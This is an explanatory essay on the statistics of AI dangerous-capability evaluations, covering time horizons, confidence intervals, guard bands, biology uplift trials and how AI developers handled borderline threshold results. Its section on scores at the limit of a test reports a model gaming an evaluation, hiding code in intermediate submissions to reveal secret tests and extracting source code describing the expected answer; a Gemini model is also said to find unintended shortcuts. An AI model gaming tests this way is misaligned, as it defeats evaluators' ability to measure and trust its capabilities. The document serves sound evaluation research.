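Completed steps are specific to one task. To compare models across many tasks, METR uses the time horizon, which it has redefined since its 2024 protocol. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. If *p* is a model's chance of completing a task that takes people *t* minutes, METR's original method fits the curve

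log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

and the 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

A published time horizon should always include the success rate, because the horizon is shorter at higher success rates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* points to the gap between METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, the horizon at 99% would be about 40 seconds. A one-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for an hour or that anyone can rely on it for hour-long tasks.

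METR wanted equal distances on its time-horizon scale to represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR had assumed a straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation to curve, and their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

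Human time is also a rough measure. METR typically had about four people attempt each task, and for 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Outside software, human time can be a poor predictor of whether models succeed. When METR tried the method on video understanding, it found little correlation between the two.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by estimating each model's latent ability. Item response theory, which testing bodies use for school examinations, estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) points out that two models with the same percentage of right answers can then receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions they got wrong. The equal percentages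 and the different ability estimates may both be correct, because they rest on different definitions of capability, so evaluators should say which definition they are using.

However, latent ability has no natural unit, so an evaluator could double every score and add 100 without losing any information. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmarks into one measure of progress, but a reader cannot tell from the index alone what a model can do. Such a scale is useful for ranking models and following a trend. The evaluator needs to add examples of the tasks that a model at a given level completes to support a statement about danger.

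### The interval

To calculate the interval around a score, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all those the evaluator might have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* unrelated questions correctly, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary from sample to sample, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error for the crossword editor's score of 54 clues out of 100 is 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from 44% to 64%. Both ends are within a percentage point of those in the interval she published.

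This formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. If the clues came from ten puzzles by ten different setters, a model that had learned one setter's habits would do well on all ten of her clues, and the hundred clues would provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this by adding the correlations within each group. For groups of *m* questions whose scores have a correlation of *r*, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.2, the editor's interval widens to 38–70%. On a real reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

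Repeating each question helps less than one might expect. Let *V* be the variance between questions in the model's true success rate, *W* the average variance between attempts at the same question, and *K* the number of attempts at each. The variance of the overall score is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

More attempts per question reduce only the second term, the variation between attempts. In Miller's example, in which the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering a model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between attempts into variation between questions, which more attempts cannot reduce.

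Later attempts at a task often add very little information, so an evaluator who counted every attempt as a separate question would publish too narrow an interval. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent given the task's length.

Milletarì and Kundu note that an evaluator who cares only about the tasks in her test can make the interval around her score as narrow as she likes by running enough attempts. If she wants to generalise to other tasks of the same kind, she needs more tasks. More attempts cannot fix an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

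### Ten trials or fewer

Many dangerous capability evaluations have only a few trials, and the usual formula works badly for them. If a model fails ten times out of ten, *p* is zero, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. This error matters most when a company wants to rule a capability out.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise Miller's approach for this reason. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual formula for large samples.) They simulated 80,000 test results, each based on 3 to 100 questions, for models whose true success rates they had set. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the observed results, also gave poor intervals for small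 tests, as did Miller's correction for related questions.

For a simple success rate they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents (2026)*, which uses the Wilson interval for a test with 35 cases, gives a formula equivalent to

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Ten failures in ten trials then give a range of 0% to 28%. A Bayesian who begins by considering every success rate equally likely gets almost the same range. *Don't Pass@k (2025)* extends the Bayesian method to tests with many questions and few attempts at each, and allows the evaluator to start from earlier evidence about the model. Software has made some of this work easier. *evalci (2026)* is a Python library that calculates intervals for related questions and for comparisons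 between models, using methods that are decades old.

With the Wilson formula, the results on AISI's 32-step network look much less certain.

| Model | Runs that finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

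The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as the first, but it may not be twice as good, or better at all. If the two were equally able, a split at least this uneven of the nine successes in twenty runs would still occur by chance 37% of the time. A real improvement is more likely because the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first never completed it.

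The shaded bands in AISI's charts of the range show the lowest and highest run at each point, but readers could mistake them for confidence intervals. Such a band tends to widen as evaluators add runs, whereas a confidence interval tends to narrow. All the runs took place on the same simulated network, so neither the band nor a confidence interval accounts for differences between that network and others.

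### Error from weak elicitation

More data reduces chance error but not the error from weak elicitation. With 10,000 clues, the editor could narrow her interval to between 53% and 55%. But if a cheat can get 70% from the same model with better tools, her score is still too low for her purpose.

Jo and Wilson write a score as the sum of the model's true performance, random error, and separate terms for the wording of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context. Random error averages out over many trials, but the effects of wording, settings and context remain because they are the same in every trial. An evaluator can measure some of these effects by rewording the questions or changing the settings, but not the effect of a technique that nobody has tried.

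Weak elicitation usually makes a score too low, so the interval needs to widen more above the score than below it. When AISI estimates time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new models. It says this limit understates what the newest ones can do. On the 32-step network, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker with a bigger token budget would probably get further than AISI did.

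The best remedy is to report the score at several levels of effort. AISI does this for the network by plotting the average number of steps against the tokens used, so readers can see the score at each budget and whether the curve has flattened. If evaluators can test only one level, they can at least describe the tools, the budget and the number of attempts.

In its 2024 protocol, METR recommended that evaluators read the record of each run that fell short of full marks, to find out whether a bug or a badly designed tool was to blame. The computing budget should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. Evaluators should also ask whether another team could quickly and predictably raise the score. If so, the score is an underestimate and doesn't support a claim that the model lacks the capability.

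### Points of comparison

A reader who learns that a model solved 54 clues also needs to know how experts and the previous model scored. The most useful comparisons use the same tasks. If the editor's next model solves 66 of the same hundred clues and she treats the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 25 points, so she can't rule out that nothing has changed. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because some questions will be easy for both and others hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the interval narrows to between about 2 and 22 points, which excludes zero. She can do this with the data she already has, but a rival who has only the two published totals can't. Miller therefore asks evaluators to publish the paired difference and the correlation as well.

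Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that the difficulty of tests should cover the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and a margin around it, so that evaluators can follow a model's progress. If every task is at the dangerous level, earlier models may all score zero, and evaluators then can't tell how far those models were from that level.

In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and described this as an improvement on GPT-5 in line with the existing trend. It separately judged the model to be a low-risk step up from one it had already examined, so a reader who disagrees with that judgement can still use the time horizon estimate.

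### A laboratory trial of uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 internet access alone. The judges did not know which group had produced each result.

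The trial's yes-or-no main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result gives no evidence that the models helped, but it does not show that they failed to help, because the interval includes both a large reduction in the completion rate and more than a doubling. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with a completion rate anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher with AI.

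The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Readers told only that there was "no significant difference" would not see this weakness and might take the result as proof of safety.

The graded results, by contrast, weakly suggest that access to AI helped. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion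 rate on every step except the last one in the molecular cloning task.

Those 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be, because the same people attempted successive steps and a group that gets ahead at the start of a task will tend to stay ahead. A second statistical model, based on how far each participant got, gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than the main outcome would have if more people had finished.

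On its main outcome, the trial did not show that AI raised the completion rate. The graded analysis suggests that a modest benefit on individual tasks is more likely than none, and that an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. Neither result supports the claim that the models provide no uplift. A policymaker worried about novices who get part of the way and then find help elsewhere would learn more from the graded analysis, while one interested only in people who complete the work alone would give more weight to the main outcome.

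These results are for the models and users in the trial. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since better models, tools and training could all increase the effect. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 does not account for such improvements.

### Scores at the limit of a test

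A graded score becomes unreliable when a model can complete nearly every task in the test. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI could still calculate a time horizon, but with a very large upper error bar, because it had no harder tasks to show where the model begins to fail. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons at all. In such a case, a lower bound is more accurate than a single figure, and the evaluator needs a harder test.

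The rules for counting success can matter even more than the ceiling. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

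| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval for the first method contains neither of the other two estimates. Each interval leaves out uncertainty about the scoring rule, so a reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would greatly underestimate the total uncertainty. It is also unclear which rule to use. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding a bug in the test as equivalent to days of engineering. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the upper end of the second interval is more than five years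 of full-time work.

METR said that it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because METR published all three figures, readers can see that the conclusion depended on this other evidence and can ask how strong that evidence was.

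## Handling a result close to the threshold

When an evaluator reports a score as an interval, the interval will sometimes contain the threshold. More trials may narrow the interval, but they take time, and meanwhile the company has to decide which safeguards to use. Laboratories that check steel parts, grocery scales or blood samples against a limit have the same problem and have developed rules for it.

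### The chance of a wrong verdict

The basic calculation is in JCGM (2012), an international guide to measurement uncertainty in conformity testing. Let *T* be the limit, *y* the measured value and *u* its standard error. If the errors follow a bell curve and there is little other evidence, the chance that the true value lies above the limit is

Φ((*y* − *T*) / *u*)

where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. Suppose the crossword editor takes 70 clues out of 100 as her limit, because that is roughly where her older models could complete one grid in five. Her standard error is about 5 points. If a model scores 66 and she declares it safe, she has a 21% chance of being wrong. At a score of exactly 70, either verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong.

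A guard band is a gap between the limit and the measured value at which the verdict changes. With a band of two standard errors, a common choice, the chance of wrongly clearing an item is at most 2.3%. The editor's cut-off of 60 is two standard errors below the limit of 70, so her safety margin is a guard band of this width. It will also produce false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 62 is eight points below the limit but would score 60 or more in about two tests out of three.

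The band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In one of JCGM's examples, police use a radar with a standard error of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings above about 107 km/h. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), advice from the global association for laboratory accreditation, gives a similar example from sport. The World Anti-Doping Agency adds 1.645 standard errors to its limit, so an athlete whose true level is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of testing above the decision value.

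Drivers and athletes get the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation does serious harm. Moving the band reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and JCGM treats where to set it as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of each error.

### Misses and false alarms

The editor's calculation leaves out how well clue scores predict whether a model can complete grids. Her records of older models cover that (averages of 70 for capable models and 50 for incapable ones, with a standard deviation of 10), and she still expects one new model in ten to be capable. If she tested 1,000 new models and used a single cut-off, she would make these errors:

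| Cut-off | Misses among 100 capable models | False alarms among 900 incapable models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 450 |
| 60 | 16 | 143 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 |

The best cut-off depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With these figures, it is 70 if the two are about equally bad, 60 if a miss is 9 times as bad, and 50 if it is 67 times as bad. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best cut-off falls to 36, and she would flag 91% of the incapable models. The test would then hardly affect what she does, so she might as well phone every winner.

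If the possible harm is catastrophic and a safeguard has few drawbacks, a company should use the safeguard without waiting for a test result. A borderline score matters more when the safeguard has serious drawbacks, such as delaying a release by months or blocking legitimate biologists.

### Two cut-offs and a middle zone

An evaluator can set separate cut-offs for ruling a capability out and ruling it in, so that not every score has to count as one or the other. Anthropic used both kinds in 2025, and considered a capability present if a score was above the rule-in cut-off. Rule-in tests set a higher standard, requiring consistent success at tasks that would be worrying in themselves. Most of the company's tests were for ruling out, because rule-in tests usually need trials with people and are much harder to run.

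Suppose the editor rules the capability out below 50 and in at 70 or more.

| Score | Capable models | Incapable models | Chance that a model in this row is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 2 | 450 | 0.5% |
| 50 to 69 | 48 | 430 | 10% |
| 70 or more | 50 | 20 | 71% |

The verdicts she does reach are more reliable than those from a single cut-off at 60, which left chances of 2% and 37%, but nearly half the models get no verdict. In this example, the label "middle zone" adds no information, because it leaves the chance at 10%, where it was before the test. The scores inside the zone are still informative. A 52 lowers the chance to 2% and a 68 raises it to 35%, so she should print the score next to the label.

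She also has to decide what to do with the models that score between 50 and 70. Treating them all as capable produces the same errors as a single cut-off at 50, and treating them all as incapable produces the same errors as a cut-off at 70. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* explicitly gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result, so anyone who uses such a zone has to supply their own.

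ILAC describes a finer scale with four results: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. A pass here is a good result and means that the value is safely inside the limit. A conditional result means that the value lies within the guard band on either side of the limit. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurement, because the same value can pass with a narrow band and fail with a wide one. It also has the customer choose the rule, since the customer bears the risk of a wrong result. In AI safety, the company that makes the model usually chooses the rule, but the public bears much of the risk.

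### What more testing can settle

If the score is in the middle zone, evaluators can test again. How much this helps depends on why the score was inconclusive.

The editor's scores vary within each group with a standard deviation of 10, or a variance of 100. Luck in which clues were chosen accounts for only 25 of that, and the other 75 comes from real differences between models, since some that are good at single clues are poor at whole grids. Another hundred clues would halve the 25 but leave the 75 unchanged. With a cut-off of 60, her miss and false-alarm rates would each fall from 16% to 14%.

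A different kind of test could do much better. Suppose she watches novices attempt whole grids with the model's help, and this test is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated errors. If she weights the two results equally, both error rates fall to about 8%. Giving the second test only to models in the middle zone saves her more than half the work and achieves almost the same improvement. She should decide the number of rounds in advance, or she will be tempted to stop when she gets a result she likes.

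A second test can also be inconclusive. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people, some with access to a version of Claude and some with only the internet. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the trial gave no evidence of uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well. If the basic tasks were easy enough to do without help, the model had little room to improve the results. Anthropic instead inferred that practical laboratory skill may be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested, and it later co-sponsored a larger trial.

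### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its procedure. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets an "alert threshold" for each group of early warning tests, meant to flag that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing. When a model crosses the threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan. In the current version (2026), an alert threshold can also take expert assessments and other information into account.

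A safety margin has to allow for progress between tests as well as for measurement error. Suppose a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous, horizons double every four months, and the company tests every six months. The horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests, so the alert threshold has to be 14 hours. If the tests might also understate the true horizon by half, the threshold has to be 7 hours.

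*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 policy, argues that a safety margin is essential because test scores are lower bounds on capability and a safety decision needs an upper bound. Evaluators can get an upper bound by adding a conservative estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation. According to the critique, OpenAI's framework mentions no such buffer, and its "High" threshold for biology leaves unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. That vagueness makes a margin hard to set, because evaluators can't measure how far a score is from a threshold that isn't defined on the same scale.

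Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11 it found an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google then tested it on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. It completed none, and Google concluded that the model was below the Critical Capability Level.

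The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Google makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts one success as a solution, so failing a challenge is fairly strong evidence about that challenge. But there are only 13 challenges, so the 95% interval for the share of similar challenges the model could solve is 0% to 23%. Google called the results preliminary and did not report how far the model got. The model scored near the top of the old test and at the bottom of the new one, and the dangerous level lies between them, in a range neither test measured. Partial credit on the new challenges would have helped most.

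Google's biology alerts are harder to follow, because someone who looked only at them would think that the models had become less capable. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the Critical Capability Level, but later analysis found that it had not. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert, although it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a set of biology benchmarks. In the meantime, Google had revised its framework to put more weight on real-world harm.

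Google's 2026 framework also allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level. This is reasonable, because a threshold that one model has already reached gives no warning about the next. But a company that changes a threshold after seeing the score faces the same temptation as the cancer researchers who searched for the best cut-off. Outsiders can judge the change only if the company publishes the old threshold, the score and the reason for the change.

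### Claude Opus 4's uplift trial

Anthropic faced a borderline result with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70×, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53×. Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk.

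Opus 4's ratio is below 2.8, but how safely below depends on what ±13 means, and Anthropic does not say so alongside the scores. It could be the standard deviation between participants, the margin of a 95% interval or the standard error of the average. To compare them, convert each into a standard error *s*, which for a standard deviation and nine participants is 13/√9, or about 4.3 points. The natural logarithm of the ratio then has a standard error of about

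√((*s*/63)² + (*s*/25)²)

The interval comes from adding and subtracting 1.96 times this figure, then converting back from logarithms. JCGM's formula, also applied to logarithms, gives the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.8.

| Meaning of the ± figure | Opus 4: 95% interval | Opus 4: chance of a true ratio above 2.8 | Sonnet 4: chance of a true ratio above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% | 0.5% |
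| 95% margin | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 5% |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 43% | 20% |

The 13 is least likely to be a standard error, because the control group's scores would then need a standard deviation of about 39 points, near the maximum for scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 25. Nearly everyone would have to have scored near zero or full marks. Whatever the 13 means, a verdict of "acceptable" for Opus 4 based on this trial alone would have had at least a 29% chance of being wrong. These chances are also approximate, because the formula is rough for such small groups and covers only differences between participants.

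Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group, because a change of a few percentage points is proportionally larger for an average of 25% than for one of 63%. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of exactly 2.8. The difference between the groups is steadier, at 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 26 to 50 if ±13 is a standard deviation.

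The upper cut-off of 5× was also impossible to reach in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, and the fact that Opus 4 stayed below 5× was no evidence of safety. Anthropic could not have known the control score beforehand, and 5× would have been possible if that score had been 20% or less. Anthropic gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define it there. If it means the difference between the groups' scores, it was impossible too, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means the score of the group with the model, then 80% was possible and Opus 4's group fell 17 points short.

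The lower cut-off of 2.8× is more useful with a guard band, a margin below it in which a result counts as undecided. If ±13 is a standard deviation, a band of two standard errors runs from 2.8× down to about 1.9×. Sonnet 4, at 1.70×, falls below the band and is cleared, while Opus 4 falls within it and is undecided. Anthropic did not announce a guard band but reached the same conclusions. It wrote that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar and that Opus 4's result was "sufficiently close" that it could not rule the capability out. Sonnet 4's result deserves some caution because the trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one.

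Anthropic called trials based on written plans substantially weaker proxies for the real world, because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. The company still used a similar uplift threshold, to be conservative.

### Two scores on virology tasks

Anthropic also had the models carry out two long virology tasks without human help. It set the rule-out cut-off at 50% and the rule-in cut-off at 80%, and said a score between them required additional evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, just above the rule-in cut-off, and 72% on the other, between the two cut-offs. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both between the cut-offs.

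Anthropic based these percentages on five attempts, scoring the first task by the best attempt and the second by whether at least one succeeded. If every attempt at the second task had the same chance of success, Opus 4's 72% would correspond to about 22% per attempt and Sonnet 4's 63.5% to about 18%. An evaluator who applied the same cut-offs to single attempts would have ruled both models out on that task. Scoring by the best of five makes sense only if an attacker could tell which attempt had worked.

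Anthropic said that Opus 4's scores on the two tasks increased its concern, and that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in cut-off. That was true of Sonnet 4, but the model was not below the rule-out cut-off either, so its scores did not settle the matter. The additional evidence better justified the decision not to require stricter safeguards for Sonnet 4. Its uplift was lower, and Deloitte's experts found it similar to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and clearly below Opus 4. A score between the two cut-offs therefore did not determine the outcome by itself. If Anthropic had treated every such score as crossing the threshold, Sonnet 4 would have needed the stricter safeguards too.

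### What Anthropic decided

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its safeguards standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It released Sonnet 4 under the less strict Level 2. The company's testing team had written a report that included scores from several versions of each model, and a second internal team had criticised the report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then made the decision.

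The company said that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not clearly rule it out, and it called the safeguards "a precautionary, provisional action". It did rule out the next level up. The company thus kept its report that the evidence was inconclusive separate from its decision to act as if the threshold had been crossed. Announcing a crossing to justify the safeguards would have overstated the evidence.

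The evidence supports the decision. The trial alone left a chance of roughly 30% or more that Opus 4's uplift exceeded the acceptable level, and the virology scores and the experts' reports also suggested that it might. Anthropic (2026) later described the burden of the Level 3 safeguards on its operations as reasonable. Acting on a 30% probability is easy to defend when the burden is manageable and the potential harm is an epidemic.

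### The "zone of ambiguity"

Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic published a rewritten policy and admitted that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached them, but the company remained quite unsure whether they had crossed them. It gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

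Rule-out tests tend to produce results close to the threshold as models improve. Suppose 99% of capable models pass a test, and so do 90% of the latest incapable ones. A fail is still informative, because it is ten times as likely from an incapable model. But a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, so it raises the probability that a model is capable from 10% to only 11%. An evaluator whose models pass twenty such tests may have learned very little, especially if the tests resemble one another.

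A demanding rule-in test could settle whether a model close to the threshold has the capability, but it takes months. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and found the results ambiguous. It added that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The results are then only indirect evidence of whether the newer models have the capability.

"Cannot rule out" is more useful for a company's own decisions than for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to urge other companies and governments to act, but it concluded that its own uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action. It also warned that safeguards for more capable models may be much harder to provide, perhaps impossible for one company alone. A company can treat every doubtful case as crossed at Level 3, but this will be harder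 when a false alarm means adopting much more demanding safeguards.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI has also acted when a model might have crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as precautionary. A table of ratings should mark which ones are precautionary, because "High" alone doesn't distinguish them from ratings based on clear evidence.

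OpenAI made two statements about Astra, later named GPT-6 Astra, on 7 August and 1 September. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that before the second statement, while the company still could not rule out "Critical" capabilities, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. It began a limited release two days after confirming that the model had crossed the threshold.

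If OpenAI had waited for a definite verdict before tightening its controls, it would have worked with the model under weaker controls for another 25 days. Critical capabilities call for safeguards during development as well as at release, so the delay would have mattered. The case supports treating a threshold as crossed when a developer cannot rule out that it has been, at least where the model may be dangerous inside the company building it.

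It is less clear what changed in those 25 days. OpenAI's testers may have found new abilities, or its Safety Advisory Group may have judged much the same evidence differently. With a published score and interval for each date, outsiders could have told which of these happened.

Of the three companies with doubtful cases, Google cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after further analysis, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was over the threshold, and Anthropic still described its position on biology as ambiguous in February 2026. A provisional status can therefore last for less than a month or for most of a year. A company that uses one should say what evidence would end it and when it will look again, because otherwise the company could put off a verdict indefinitely.

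### Who has to prove what

By June 2026, Anthropic's policy had separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). That month, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2. It also said that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still introduced protective measures for both kinds of risk.

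Some critics see a bias in thresholds like CB-2, which describe the end of a long process. Evaluators can test only proxies, such as knowledge, planning and separate steps. They need evidence for almost the whole process to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it hasn't. Even evaluators acting in good faith would then tend towards "not crossed".

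A simple calculation shows how large the bias toward missed crossings could be. Suppose the process has eight steps, and the company announces a crossing only if its tests show that the model can help with all eight. Each test detects a real ability 90% of the time and gives a false positive 10% of the time when the ability is absent, and the errors are independent. A model that can help with every step will pass all eight tests only 43% of the time, so the company will miss the crossing 57% of the time. A model that can help with all but one step will cause a false alarm only about 5% of the time.

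One reply is that a missing step may be a real obstacle. If a model can help with seven steps but everyone who tries the eighth fails, no weapon gets built, and "not crossed" is correct. A company that announced crossings on weak evidence would also make its announcements less believable when the danger was clear. And Mythos 5 got protective measures even though it was judged not to have crossed the threshold. Critics answer that those measures were voluntary, so the company can weaken them later without breaking a commitment.

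The case of Opus 4 is a stronger reply. Its threshold also described an end state, in which people with basic training make or obtain a weapon and use it. Anthropic had no demonstration of that, and every plan in its trial had critical failures, yet it applied the safeguards because it could not rule the capability out. Since the capability had to be ruled out rather than proven, uncertainty about one step was not enough to avoid the safeguards. The bias therefore comes from combining an end-state threshold with a rule that safeguards apply only once the threshold is proven to have been crossed.

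The critics are right that such a rule will miss dangerous models, and the more steps it requires, the more it will miss. Companies can reduce the problem by adding warning levels for partial progress. Even without warning levels, a company can state how likely a crossing must be before it acts. If it had committed to act at a 10% chance for CB-2, its evaluators would have to argue that the chance was below 10%, and uncertainty about a single step would rarely be enough to support that claim.

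## Turning graded scores into a risk estimate

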